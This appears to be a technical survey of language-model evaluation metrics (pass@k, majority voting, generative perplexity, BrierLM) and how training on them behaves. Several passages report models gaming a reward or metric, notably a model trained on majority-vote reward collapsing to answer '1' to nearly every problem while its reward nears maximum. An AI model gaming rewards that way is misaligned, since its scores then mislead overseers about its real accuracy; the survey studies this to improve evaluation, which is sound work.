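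### Guessing, and minimum success rates

A generator that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, and its pass@8 is 1 − 0.75^8, or 0.90. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from OMEGA, a collection of generated mathematics problems. One set of test problems has only 30 distinct answers, and an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model reached a pass@k of 1 on it with 8,192 attempts, before any reinforcement learning on such problems. Uniform guessing among 30 values would reach 0.987 with 128 attempts.

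They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

For k = 1, all success-rate thresholds have equal weight. At k = 256, 90% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.9%, so pass@256 depends almost entirely on whether a model solves a problem at least occasionally.

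A minimum success rate excludes guesses only if it is higher than the success rate of guessing. Cover@0.2 still gives full marks to a random choice among four options. The choice of τ also affects which policies score best. In the two-answer example, a coin flip gets a perfect Cover@0.2 whatever q is. Any policy that gives the likelier answer at least 80% of the time gets the best possible Cover@0.8, even if the generator has fully collapsed. Evaluators can show this trade-off by reporting several thresholds. They also need many samples per problem, because a sharp threshold is not a polynomial in p and no fixed number of samples gives an unbiased estimate of it.

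Another remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduces CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if the answer is right and a second language model judges the reasoning correct. This addresses lucky guesses directly, but it makes the score depend on the judge. The paper uses a judge with 8 billion parameters and has it check each solution several times.

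### Pass@k before and after reinforcement learning

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) started an ongoing dispute. It compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

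The trained models could solve almost no problems that the base models couldn't. With repeated sampling, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model find its existing solutions more often but doesn't teach it to solve new problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions did better than its base model at every k.

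They also tracked one GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model. The test set has 821 olympiad-level problems from the same source as the training problems. MATH500 is an easier benchmark. All values are percentages.

| Training steps | Test set, pass@1 | Test set, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
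| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 comes in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 on the test set falls by only 0.8 points, or about seven problems. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rises by 3.2 points and pass@256 falls by 4.4. In a separate comparison of six training algorithms, three finished slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the test set, and all six finished above it on MATH500. Training therefore does not always lower pass@k, even in the data that started the dispute, and the length of training seems to matter a lot.

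Lower randomness (entropy) in the outputs explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the loss to problems that the base model solves only rarely. Suppose it solves a problem in 1% of attempts, which gives a pass@256 of 0.92. If training reduces the success rate to zero, pass@1 drops by 0.01 and pass@256 by 0.92. If training raises the success rate on another problem from 50% to 100%, pass@1 rises by 0.5 and pass@256 barely changes. Many changes of both kinds can leave a model with a much better pass@1 and a worse pass@256.

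GRPO seldom reinforces rare solutions. With a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer. All eight advantages are then zero, so the group doesn't affect the update. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the shared parameters, and the rare solution can disappear before training reinforces it. Zhou notes that exactly maximizing the expected reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model, would make every correct solution more likely, so the loss of rare solutions comes from training on small groups.

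To test this explanation, Zhou drew eight samples per problem from the base model. If at least one was correct, the model was trained on that problem as usual. If none was, a penalty kept the model close to the base model on that problem. Over three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and pass@k at large k compared with ordinary GRPO. The result supports the explanation, although the method can only preserve solutions that the base model has.

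Concentrating on one correct solution, as Lochab and colleagues describe, lowers pass@k less directly. On the training problem, p stays the same whichever correct solution the model uses. Pass@k can fall only on other problems, where the favoured method fails and a suppressed one would have worked.

Critics of Yue and colleagues question whether success at large k shows any ability to reason. Dragoi and colleagues trained models on five kinds of OMEGA problem and tested them on versions that differed from the training problems. On average, the starting model solved 15% of problems at least a fifth of the time and 1% at least four-fifths of the time. After GRPO, the figures were 23% and 12%. On the problem set with few possible answers, the starting model led at large k but fell far behind when problems counted only if solved at least 2.5% of the time. These results show that training made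 the models more reliable, but not that the starting model's rare successes were guesses.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one validly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 of these hardest problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that valid reasoning supported most correct answers in a random sample. In the CoT-Pass@K paper, by contrast, the judge rejected many of the base model's solutions, while the trained model's scores stayed high. People read the solutions in the first two studies and a small language model graded them in the third, so it is hard to tell which conclusion is more accurate. The programming results favour Yue and colleagues, since the curves crossed there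 as well and a program is very unlikely to pass all its unit tests by luck.

Guessing probably inflates the base model's lead on problems with few possible answers, but it can't explain the whole pattern. It is less clear whether the pattern reflects a limit of reinforcement learning itself or of particular ways of doing it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum (a planned order of training problems) can take a model beyond its base. The experiments by Yue and colleagues, Dragoi and colleagues, and Zhou all used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about much larger models trained for longer.

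### Training on pass@k

If developers will use k attempts, they can train for k attempts. The derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k is

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

times the derivative of p, so training on pass@k is ordinary training with a different weight for each problem. At k = 8, a problem with a 1% success rate has a weight of 7.5, one with 10% a weight of 3.8, and one with 50% a weight of only 0.06.

The weight is never negative, so on a problem where the model can identify the right answer, pass@k is highest at p = 1 for every k. Training on pass@k rewards varied answers only when the model can't determine which answer a question needs, as in the two-answer example. Pass@k also doesn't depend on how the model divides its probability among several correct solutions, which is why some developers add a direct reward for diversity.

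Max@k extends pass@k to rewards other than 0 and 1 by replacing "at least one correct" with the highest reward among the k samples. It favours samples of uneven quality. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of eight samples is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so a generator that lowers its average reward by 1 and raises its standard deviation by 1 gains 0.42 in max@8.

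A training program has to turn these goals into a separate score for each rollout. Giving all k rollouts the reward of the whole set produces the correct update on average, but the update is noisy because wrong rollouts share the credit for a correct one. If the program also subtracts the mean reward within that set, every rollout's score becomes zero. Tang and colleagues score each rollout by taking the set's reward and subtracting the best reward among the other k − 1 rollouts. With rewards of 0 and 1, a rollout then gets credit only if it is correct and all the others are wrong.

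Walder and Karkhanis (2025) use a group of n rollouts, with n at least k, and average over all possible sets of k, much as the unbiased estimator does. In one version, each rollout's reward is the average pass@k of the sets that contain it. In another, it is the average amount by which the rollout improves on k − 1 others. Zhipeng Chen and colleagues (2025) instead treat each possible set as a rollout in GRPO. They subtract the sets' average reward from each set's reward, divide by the standard deviation of the sets' rewards, and give each rollout the average result for the sets that contain it.

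For a group of eight rollouts with two correct ones and k = 2, the methods give these values, leaving out a constant factor:

| Method | Correct rollout | Wrong rollout | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary centring, without division (pass@1) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Walder and Karkhanis, average of sets | 1 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Walder and Karkhanis, improvement on others | 0.86 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Zhipeng Chen and colleagues | 1.07 | −0.36 | 0 |
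| Leave-two-out | 0.71 | −0.24 | 0 |

In the rows that average zero, a correct rollout's value is three times as large as a wrong one's and has the opposite sign, because two correct rollouts have to balance six wrong ones. The choice of method can therefore change only how much the whole group counts, which is the same per-problem weight as before, calculated from a sample.

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, showed that differentiating pass@k and adjusting GRPO's advantages are two descriptions of the same thing. Each adjustment of this kind corresponds to maximizing some function of the success rate. With large groups, Zhipeng Chen and colleagues' method maximizes

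(2/k) arcsin(√pass@k)

and ordinary GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin(√p). The arcsine comes from dividing by the standard deviation.

For a single problem this function rises whenever pass@k does, but the change matters when the model has to compromise between questions it can't tell apart. In the two-answer example with q = 0.7 and k = 2, pass@2 is highest when the model answers A 70% of the time, while the arcsine version is highest at 90%. (This calculation, too, is not from the paper.) Dividing by the standard deviation therefore brings back much of the collapse that training on pass@2 should prevent.

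*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different flaw in Walder and Karkhanis's second version. That version gives the right gradient on average, but its advantages are never negative, so their average is above zero. This adds random variation to every update, because training raises the probability of whichever correct rollouts it samples and never directly lowers the probability of a wrong one.

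Subtracting the average value of the other rollouts biases the gradient, because each of those values depends partly on the rollout being judged. The leave-two-out method instead recalculates the other rollouts' values without the judged rollout, then subtracts their average. This keeps the gradient unbiased and makes the advantages in each group sum to zero, but it requires at least k + 1 rollouts per group. In a small simulated problem, the error from subtracting the original average stayed roughly constant as the simulation grew, while the error from leave-two-out kept shrinking.

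Takashiro and colleagues trained two language models with k = 2 and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Compared with Walder and Karkhanis's version, leave-two-out improved average pass@256 by 5.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4% for a 3-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, an approximate measure of gradient noise was also 77% lower at the end of training. Ordinary GRPO remained competitive at very small k. These gains are not evidence against Zhipeng Chen and colleagues' method, because its advantages already sum to zero.

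### Problems that the model never solves

Giving hard problems a high weight can't help if no rollout is correct. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 128 attempts, and trained the model on them with several pass@k objectives. With larger values of k, the model consistently solved fewer of the problems within eight attempts and earned a lower average reward.

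The weight k(1 − p)^(k−1) is at most k, and it multiplies a signal that approaches zero as p does. In a simple model with one adjustable log-odds value per problem, the product is kp(1 − p)^k, which is largest at p = 1/(k + 1). Learning is therefore fastest at a success rate of 50% in ordinary training and 11% in pass@8 training. At 0.1%, the pass@8 signal is about eight times as strong as the ordinary one, but it is still only 0.008, compared with ordinary training's maximum of 0.25.

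Qu and colleagues add that pass@k training narrows the gap between correct and wrong rollouts by giving wrong ones part of the reward. They used Walder and Karkhanis's first version of the formula. With one correct rollout out of eight, a wrong rollout gets 1/7 of the correct one's reward at k = 2, 3/7 at k = 4 and all of it at k = 8, where the model learns nothing. But the formula also multiplies all rewards by k/n, so the absolute gap grows from 0.125 at k = 1 to 0.21 at k = 2 and 0.29 at k = 4. Whether a moderate k narrows the gap in practice depends on how the training program scales its rewards.

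Adding easier problems didn't help either. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on 256 easier problems mixed with 256 hard ones, its progress on the hard problems soon levelled off, below what it achieved by training on the hard ones alone. This fits Zhou's explanation that updates from easier problems crowd out rare solutions to harder ones.

The POPE method adds the opening of a human-written solution to each hard problem, just long enough for the model to succeed occasionally, and trains on the problem both with and without this help. The model learns only from its own continuations, not by imitating the human text. What it learned carried over to the problems without help, and it solved 10% more of the hard training problems with 16 attempts. On two 2025 mathematics competitions, its best results were 58% for pass@1 and 83% for pass@16, compared with 48% and 77% before training. Reinforcement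 learning with outside information can therefore raise both pass@1 and pass@k, at least for k up to 16.

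## Majority voting and vote shares

Pass@k assumes that someone can check every attempt. When nobody can, developers often use self-consistency, sampling several answers to the same question and returning the most frequent one. Many also treat the winning answer's share of the votes as a confidence, so seven votes out of ten are read as 70% confidence. With a collapsed generator, this vote share can be a very bad measure of confidence even when voting is ideal for choosing the answer.

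### Choosing an answer

Take the two-answer question from the pass@k example again, where A is right with probability q. Let M be the probability that A wins the vote. The expected accuracy is

qM + (1 − q)(1 − M) = 1 − q + (2q − 1)M

If q is above one half, accuracy rises with M, and M is largest when the generator always answers A. When q = 0.75, a generator that always answers A has accuracy 0.75. If the generator instead answers A 75% of the time, a vote over five samples picks A with probability M = 0.896, so accuracy is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.896 = 0.698. With 15 samples, the varied generator's accuracy rises to 0.741, but it never exceeds 0.75 however many samples are used.

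This ranking is right for someone who needs one answer, because A is always the most likely to be correct. Voting makes a varied generator behave like one that has collapsed onto A, so a generator that has already collapsed scores no worse. But the score is useless as a test of the distribution. With few votes, a collapsed generator scores higher than one with the correct probabilities, and with very many votes, generators that answer A 60%, 75% or 100% of the time all score about 0.75.

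Voting helps most when a question has one definite answer and the model's errors are scattered. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time and needs 40 votes to reach 90% accuracy. If the model is right only 40% of the time, 40 votes reduce its accuracy to 10%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small language models, going from one vote to 64 lowered accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the entropy of next-word probabilities could identify which problems to vote on.

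Taubenfeld and colleagues tried to improve majority voting by weighting each answer according to the model's confidence in it. Across nine models, ten votes with the best weighting were as accurate as 18.6 ordinary votes, although accuracy at ten votes rose by only 1.1%. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that weighting did not beat plain voting in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model after correction for multiple tests. These results may not conflict, because the studies used different models and methods, and a gain of about 1% is hard to detect in a single combination.

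In Taubenfeld and colleagues' tests, the best-calibrated confidence measure was the least useful for weighting votes. They explain this with the example of a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated if it assigns 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one, but then all votes on the same question get equal weight.

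### Estimating voting accuracy from stored answers

An evaluator can estimate the accuracy of a k-answer vote in the same way as pass@k, by averaging the result over every set of k stored answers. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) shows how to calculate this average exactly from the number of votes for each answer, without listing the sets. In 14 of 15 timing tests, this method was faster than averaging over 2,000 random sets.

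Drawing votes with replacement brings back the self-pair problem, because one stored answer can be counted more than once. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and only one wrong answer is possible. A majority vote over three fresh samples is right with probability 0.844. Drawing three votes with replacement underestimates this probability, giving 0.771 on average from three stored answers and 0.835 from thirty. On questions that the model usually gets wrong, the estimate is too high. The estimate is exact for a generator that always gives the same answer.

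Pass@k depends only on how many answers are correct, but voting accuracy also depends on whether the wrong answers agree. Gui and colleagues give an example with 20 stored answers, eight of them correct, where each vote uses nine of the 20. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if all 12 wrong answers are the same and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. Pass@9 is 99.9% in both cases.

These two extremes are the tightest bounds that correctness records alone can give when all correct answers are identical and every answer counts as a vote. Knowing how many outputs contained no valid answer and how many answer options the question had narrows the range. Gui and colleagues calculated nine-vote accuracy for four model configurations on SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of graduate-level questions. Correctness records alone left ranges 16 to 33 percentage points wide, and adding both counts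 reduced them to 8 to 14 points. With only two options, the records and the number of invalid outputs determine the accuracy, because all valid wrong answers must be the same.

Even the narrower ranges rarely show whether more votes help on average. For all four SuperGPQA configurations, the range for going from 9 to 17 votes included both gains and losses, while the full vote counts showed gains of 0.2 to 0.6 points. Researchers therefore can't settle such questions later if a benchmark publishes only right-or-wrong records.

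The missing information can also differ between models. Althoubi compared otherwise identical models with a reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. The overall harm to voting was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could change the outcome.

### Vote shares as probabilities

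A vote share is a probability forecast from a small ensemble, so the adjusted Brier score, which removes the penalty on variety, applies to it. Each possible answer gets its own yes-or-no forecast, with its share of the votes as the probability that it is right. If ten votes split 7, 2 and 1, the three answers get probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Answer | Votes | A is right, plug-in | A is right, adjusted | B is right, plug-in | B is right, adjusted |
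|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.090 | 0.067 | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| B | 2 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.640 | 0.622 |
| C | 1 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 0.140 | 0.089 | 1.140 | 1.089 |

The correction depends on how the votes split, so it can change which generator looks better. In the two-answer example with q = 0.75 and ten votes, a generator that answers A 75% of the time has an expected plug-in score of 0.2063 for answer A alone. One that answers A 80% of the time has 0.2060, so the overconfident generator scores slightly better. Their adjusted scores are 0.1875 and 0.1900, so the correct generator scores better after the correction.

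By contrast, Yang and colleagues' correction can't change a ranking, because it deals with noise in the measured success rate, which every method has to predict. Noise in a vote share affects only one of the competing forecasts, so it can change the ranking. In their results for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, a linear probe that predicts the success rate from the model's internal activations scored 0.110. The share of the most frequent answer scored 0.112 with ten votes and 0.105 with twenty, so the ranking of the two methods depended on the number of votes.

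More votes don't always improve the score. For gpt-oss-20b on the same questions, it worsened from 0.127 with five votes to 0.141 with twenty. Yang and colleagues note that if a model's most frequent answer is wrong, extra votes only make the estimate of a misleading confidence more precise.

### The winner's share

The adjusted score treats each answer's share separately, but most systems report only the winner's share. Because the same votes determine the winner and measure its support, luck inflates the winner's share on average. If a generator is equally likely to give either of two answers, each has a true share of 50%, but the winner's share averages 62% in a ten-vote poll and 75% in a three-vote poll.

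Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) studies it in randomized experiments, where someone picks the best-performing option and estimates its effect from the same data. The upward bias is largest in small samples and near-ties, and some corrections overcorrect in those cases. When one option is clearly ahead, a correction is usually unnecessary.

Scoring only the winner also makes the adjusted Brier score unfair when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose a generator gives ten different wrong answers. The winner, chosen at random, has a share of 0.1 and is wrong, so its plug-in score is 0.01 and the correction subtracts 0.01. The result is zero, a perfect score. The generator can't answer the question, even though 10% confidence in a wrong answer is a small error. Scoring every answer, including the right one that received no votes, gives a total of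 1. The problem doesn't arise with only two possible answers, because the errors in the winner's and loser's shares are the same size.

A simple remedy for the inflated share is to choose the answer with one set of samples and measure its support with another. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use the smallest version, sampling one answer and checking whether a second, independent sample agrees with it. Given the first answer, this check is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of how often the model would repeat it. They pool such pairs over many questions to learn to predict the repeat rate from a single response. The method needs no correct answers, but it guarantees calibration to the model's agreement with itself, which may differ from its accuracy.

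### Whether agreement means correctness

In Zollo and colleagues' tests, agreement tracked correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset, covering mathematics and factual questions. The evidence is much less encouraging on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate course had drawn from three models in the gpt-4.1 family, which newer ones have since replaced. The questions came from the AIME competition and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

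The rank correlation between agreement among a model's samples and the correctness of its majority answer was positive in all 12 comparisons, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. Samples from the largest model, gpt-4.1, agreed the most, but their agreement was the least reliable signal of correctness. On GPQA, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. For the smaller gpt-4.1-mini on the same questions, the figures were 62% and 36%, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher.

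Part of this agreement came from the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, gpt-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer for only 35% of them. Agreement between different models is not strong evidence either. On 15 questions that both gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, about twice as often as expected by chance. The comparison with Claude was small. Some GPQA questions may also have incorrect answer keys, which would exaggerate both problems.

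Such errors can occur even when the samples are independent. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes a way to separate a model's stable preference for one wrong answer from any further dependence between samples.

Agreement can still save computation. In Ding's data, stopping once enough samples agreed used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate.

### Rewarding the majority answer

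Some developers also use agreement as a training reward when they have no reference answers to check against. The model produces a group of rollouts for each question. Each rollout that gives the group's most frequent answer earns 1, and the others earn 0, so the average reward is the share of rollouts that gave that answer. A model that always gives the same answer to a question gets the maximum average reward of 1, even if the answer is wrong.

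*The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this training as a race between answers. In its simplest form, the update changes the log-odds score (logit) of answer a in proportion to

(N_a/G) × (1{a = L} − f)

where N_a is the number of votes for a, G the group size, L the leading answer and f its share. If eight rollouts split 5 to 3, the leader gains 5/8 × 3/8 = 0.234 and the other answer loses the same amount. Correctness doesn't enter the formula. In the experiments, a question counted as decided once an answer reached a probability of 95%. Of 1,792 decided questions on which training continued to 300 steps, none later changed its winner.

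The method therefore depends on the model's initial preferences. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with two possible answers, the wrong answer is the true majority if the model's success rate is below one half. Larger groups then make the reward favour the wrong answer more often. At a success rate of 40%, it does so 60% of the time with one vote and 73% with nine.

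Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, observed a more extreme failure. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics problems with the majority reward plus a reward for correct formatting. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, almost the maximum of 2, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to nearly every problem, which was the correct answer for about 2.4% of the problems.

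The model uses the same parameters for every question, so making "1" more likely on one problem can make it more likely on others, where it may then win the vote too. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model does little to stop this, because it adds up over all the words in a response, and changing only the final answer adds less to it than changing the reasoning. In measurements during training, the answer tokens (short pieces of text) moved away from the original model much faster than the reasoning did, which fits this explanation.

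Ye and colleagues' remedy, OM-GRPO, still calculates the reward from the answers but excludes the answer tokens from the update, training only on the reasoning and formatting tokens. It also replaces the all-or-nothing reward with each answer's share of the votes. To get more votes with little extra computation, it prompts the model with pairs of its own solutions and asks for only a final answer, which expands eight votes to 64.

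These are average scores over nine benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | Majority reward | OM-GRPO | Reward from correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

The majority-reward results come from the best checkpoint before collapse, which a developer without correct answers would have trouble identifying. Removing the mask from OM-GRPO brought the collapse back. Training was stable when answer tokens received a quarter of the normal update, but half the normal update led to a gradual decline and three quarters to a rapid collapse. Starting with a stronger model delayed the damage but did not prevent it. With the majority reward, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%. With OM-GRPO, it ended at 80.3%.

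Even with the mask, the reward is highest when all answers agree, because the average vote share across a group's answers is the plug-in estimate of the collision probability. Ye and colleagues argue that reaching agreement through the reasoning alone would require large changes to many tokens, which the penalty for departing from the original model discourages. This makes collapse unlikely but still possible.

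Some narrowing remained with OM-GRPO when training used the test questions themselves, without the correct answers. On problems from the AMC, another American mathematics competition, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's pass@8 fell from 49% before training to 31% with the majority reward and 41% with OM-GRPO. Its average single-attempt accuracy rose from 17% to 21% and 22%, respectively.

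## Scoring free text: generative perplexity and BrierLM

Counting votes works for short answers but not for essays, because two essays on the same prompt almost never match word for word. Developers therefore often score each text separately and average the results. An average of this kind cannot reveal that a generator keeps writing the same text.

### A second model as judge

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. On real text that the model has not seen, perplexity is the logarithmic score in another form, so it is best when the model's probabilities are right.

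An ordinary language model assigns a probability to each token, so its perplexity is easy to calculate. Diffusion language models start from noise or blanks and refine a whole text over many steps. Too many paths lead to the same text to add up all their probabilities, so developers can usually calculate only a bound on the perplexity, and this bound is tighter for some kinds of model than for others.

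Generative perplexity reverses the roles. The generator writes the texts, and a second model, usually GPT-2 Large from 2019, rates how predictable they are. For texts x₁ to x_m it equals

exp(−Σ_j log R(x_j) / total number of tokens)

where R(x) is the judge's probability for text x. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, split the expected value of −log R(x) into two parts:

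H(G) + KL(G‖R)

H(G) is the generator's entropy, which measures how much its texts vary. KL(G‖R) measures the mismatch between the generator and the judge, and is zero when their distributions match. Ordinary perplexity splits in the same way, but its entropy term describes the real text and is the same for every model. In generative perplexity, a generator can lower the entropy term by writing less varied texts. The generator with the best possible score writes only the text to which the judge gives the highest probability, and it scores better than a generator that reproduces the judge's distribution exactly.

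Developers first noticed a cruder failure, in which texts that repeat a phrase over and over get a low perplexity. As *Generative Frontiers* (2026) describes, they began to report token entropy as well:

−Σ_v p̂(v) log p̂(v)

where p̂(v) is the share of a text's tokens that are v. They calculate this within each text and then average over texts. A text that repeats a single token has an entropy of zero, but a thousand copies of a varied article have the same average entropy as the article itself.

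### Copies that improve the score

For any score s(x) of a single text, a generator's average score is Σ G(x)s(x), where G(x) is its probability of writing x. This average can't be better than the best single score, so no generator can have a better average than one that always writes the best-scoring text. This holds for perplexity, human ratings, language-model judges, and the reward models used in post-training, which rate one response at a time.

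Adding a second score of the same kind doesn't help much. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that generators that produce at most two different texts can reach every best trade-off between two such scores. In *Open CDLM*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that for any generator of equal-length texts, some generator that produces at most three different texts has exactly the same generative perplexity and average token entropy.

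The proof can be pictured by plotting each text as a point, with its average −log R per token on one axis and its token entropy on the other. A generator's averages on the two axes also form a point, which is a weighted average of its texts' points and so lies inside the polygon formed by the outermost ones. If that polygon is divided into triangles between its corners, the generator's point falls inside one of them. The three texts at that triangle's corners, suitably weighted, give the same two averages. Drawing more samples only makes the estimates of these averages more precise.

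*SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with 3,000 real passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. As copies of a single passage replaced a growing share of the others, generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9, while token entropy stayed within 0.001 of 5.437.

Jiang and colleagues chose the passage to copy more carefully, taking the one with the lowest perplexity among those with above-average entropy. Copying it 512 times lowered generative perplexity from 15.14 to 6.43 and raised entropy from 5.443 to 5.735, so both scores were better than those of real text. Checking for exact duplicates would not have been enough, because generative perplexity was still only 5.54 when they made many distinct versions of one article by changing only names and numbers.

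Franca and Tong built four text generators that need no training. One of them, Periodic-400, repeats the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, so it produces the same nonsense every time. Its generative perplexity was 19.6 and its entropy 5.93, compared with 17.1 and 5.48 for real text. Of 12 trained models, only CoBit-M, a diffusion model, had a lower perplexity than Periodic-400, at 19.3.

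CoBit-M's texts also overlapped heavily with one another in short word sequences, averaging 0.545 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.050 for real text. CoBit-M ranked last of the 12 on measures that compare whole collections of texts, but it ranked third when Nemotron, a large language model, judged the texts in pairs.

Generative perplexity still seems to track fluency when nobody is exploiting it, since its ranking of the 12 trained models had a correlation of 0.90 with Nemotron's. But it can't show whether the generator can produce more than one fluent text.

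Subtracting the generator's entropy would correct for this, but a realistic number of samples is far too small to estimate that entropy. Virtually every text in a set of 1,024 long texts is unique, so the plug-in estimate is about log 1,024 whether the generator can write thousands of texts or billions. Franca and Tong also tried measuring how much the token at each position varies across texts, which detects exact copies. But a generator that writes 512 random tokens and then repeats them got a better adjusted score than any trained diffusion model.

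### Two samples and one reference

A proper score avoids the problem by comparing samples with one another as well as with real text. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, needed such a score for CALM, a language model that can't state probabilities. CALM generates a vector, which a decoder turns into a chunk of several tokens, usually four. Their metric, BrierLM, starts from the Brier score, written so that higher is better:

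2P(y) − Σ_x P(x)²

Here P(y) is the generator's probability of the reference text y, and the sum is the collision probability. As with the adjusted Brier score, two independent samples x₁ and x₂ are enough for an unbiased estimate:

1{x₁ = y} + 1{x₂ = y} − 1{x₁ = x₂}

where each term is 1 if the two texts match and 0 otherwise. This is one minus the summed adjusted Brier score for an ensemble of two.

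Suppose that real texts continue a certain prompt with A in 50% of cases, B in 30% and C in 20%, and that the generator has the same probabilities. If the reference is A, there are three possible results:

- At least one sample is A, with probability 0.75, and the score is 1.
- One sample is B and the other C, with probability 0.12, and the score is 0.
- Both are B or both are C, with probability 0.13, and the score is −1.

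The average is 0.75 − 0.13 = 0.62, which matches the formula's value of 2 × 0.5 − 0.38. Averaged over all three references, the correct generator scores 0.38. A generator that always writes A is equally likely to score 1 or −1, so it averages 0.

Now suppose that a developer saves computation by drawing one sample and using it as both x₁ and x₂. It always matches itself, so the last term is always 1. A less obvious mistake is to draw two samples but estimate the collision probability from all four ordered pairs, including the two self-pairs. The expected scores are then:

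| Probabilities of A, B and C | Two independent samples | One sample used twice | Two samples, self-pairs included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 (correct) | 0.38 | −0.24 | 0.07 |
| 0.67, 0.27, 0.07 | 0.33 | −0.15 | 0.09 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using one sample twice ranks the three generators in exactly the wrong order. Including self-pairs puts the moderately overconfident generator first.

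### From single tokens to long texts

BrierLM applies this score to sequences of one to four tokens. For Brier-n, two sequences match only if all n tokens are the same. The final score is the geometric mean of the four values, multiplied by 100:

100 × (Brier-1 × Brier-2 × Brier-3 × Brier-4)^(1/4)

To check BrierLM, Shao and colleagues calculated it for ordinary language models at many points during training and compared it with cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. The correlation was −0.966, and the rank correlation was −0.991. The two measures agreed closely, but the models were trained on plain text, where both measures improve as training goes on. This doesn't show that they would agree about a model before and after post-training, when accuracy can rise while variety falls.

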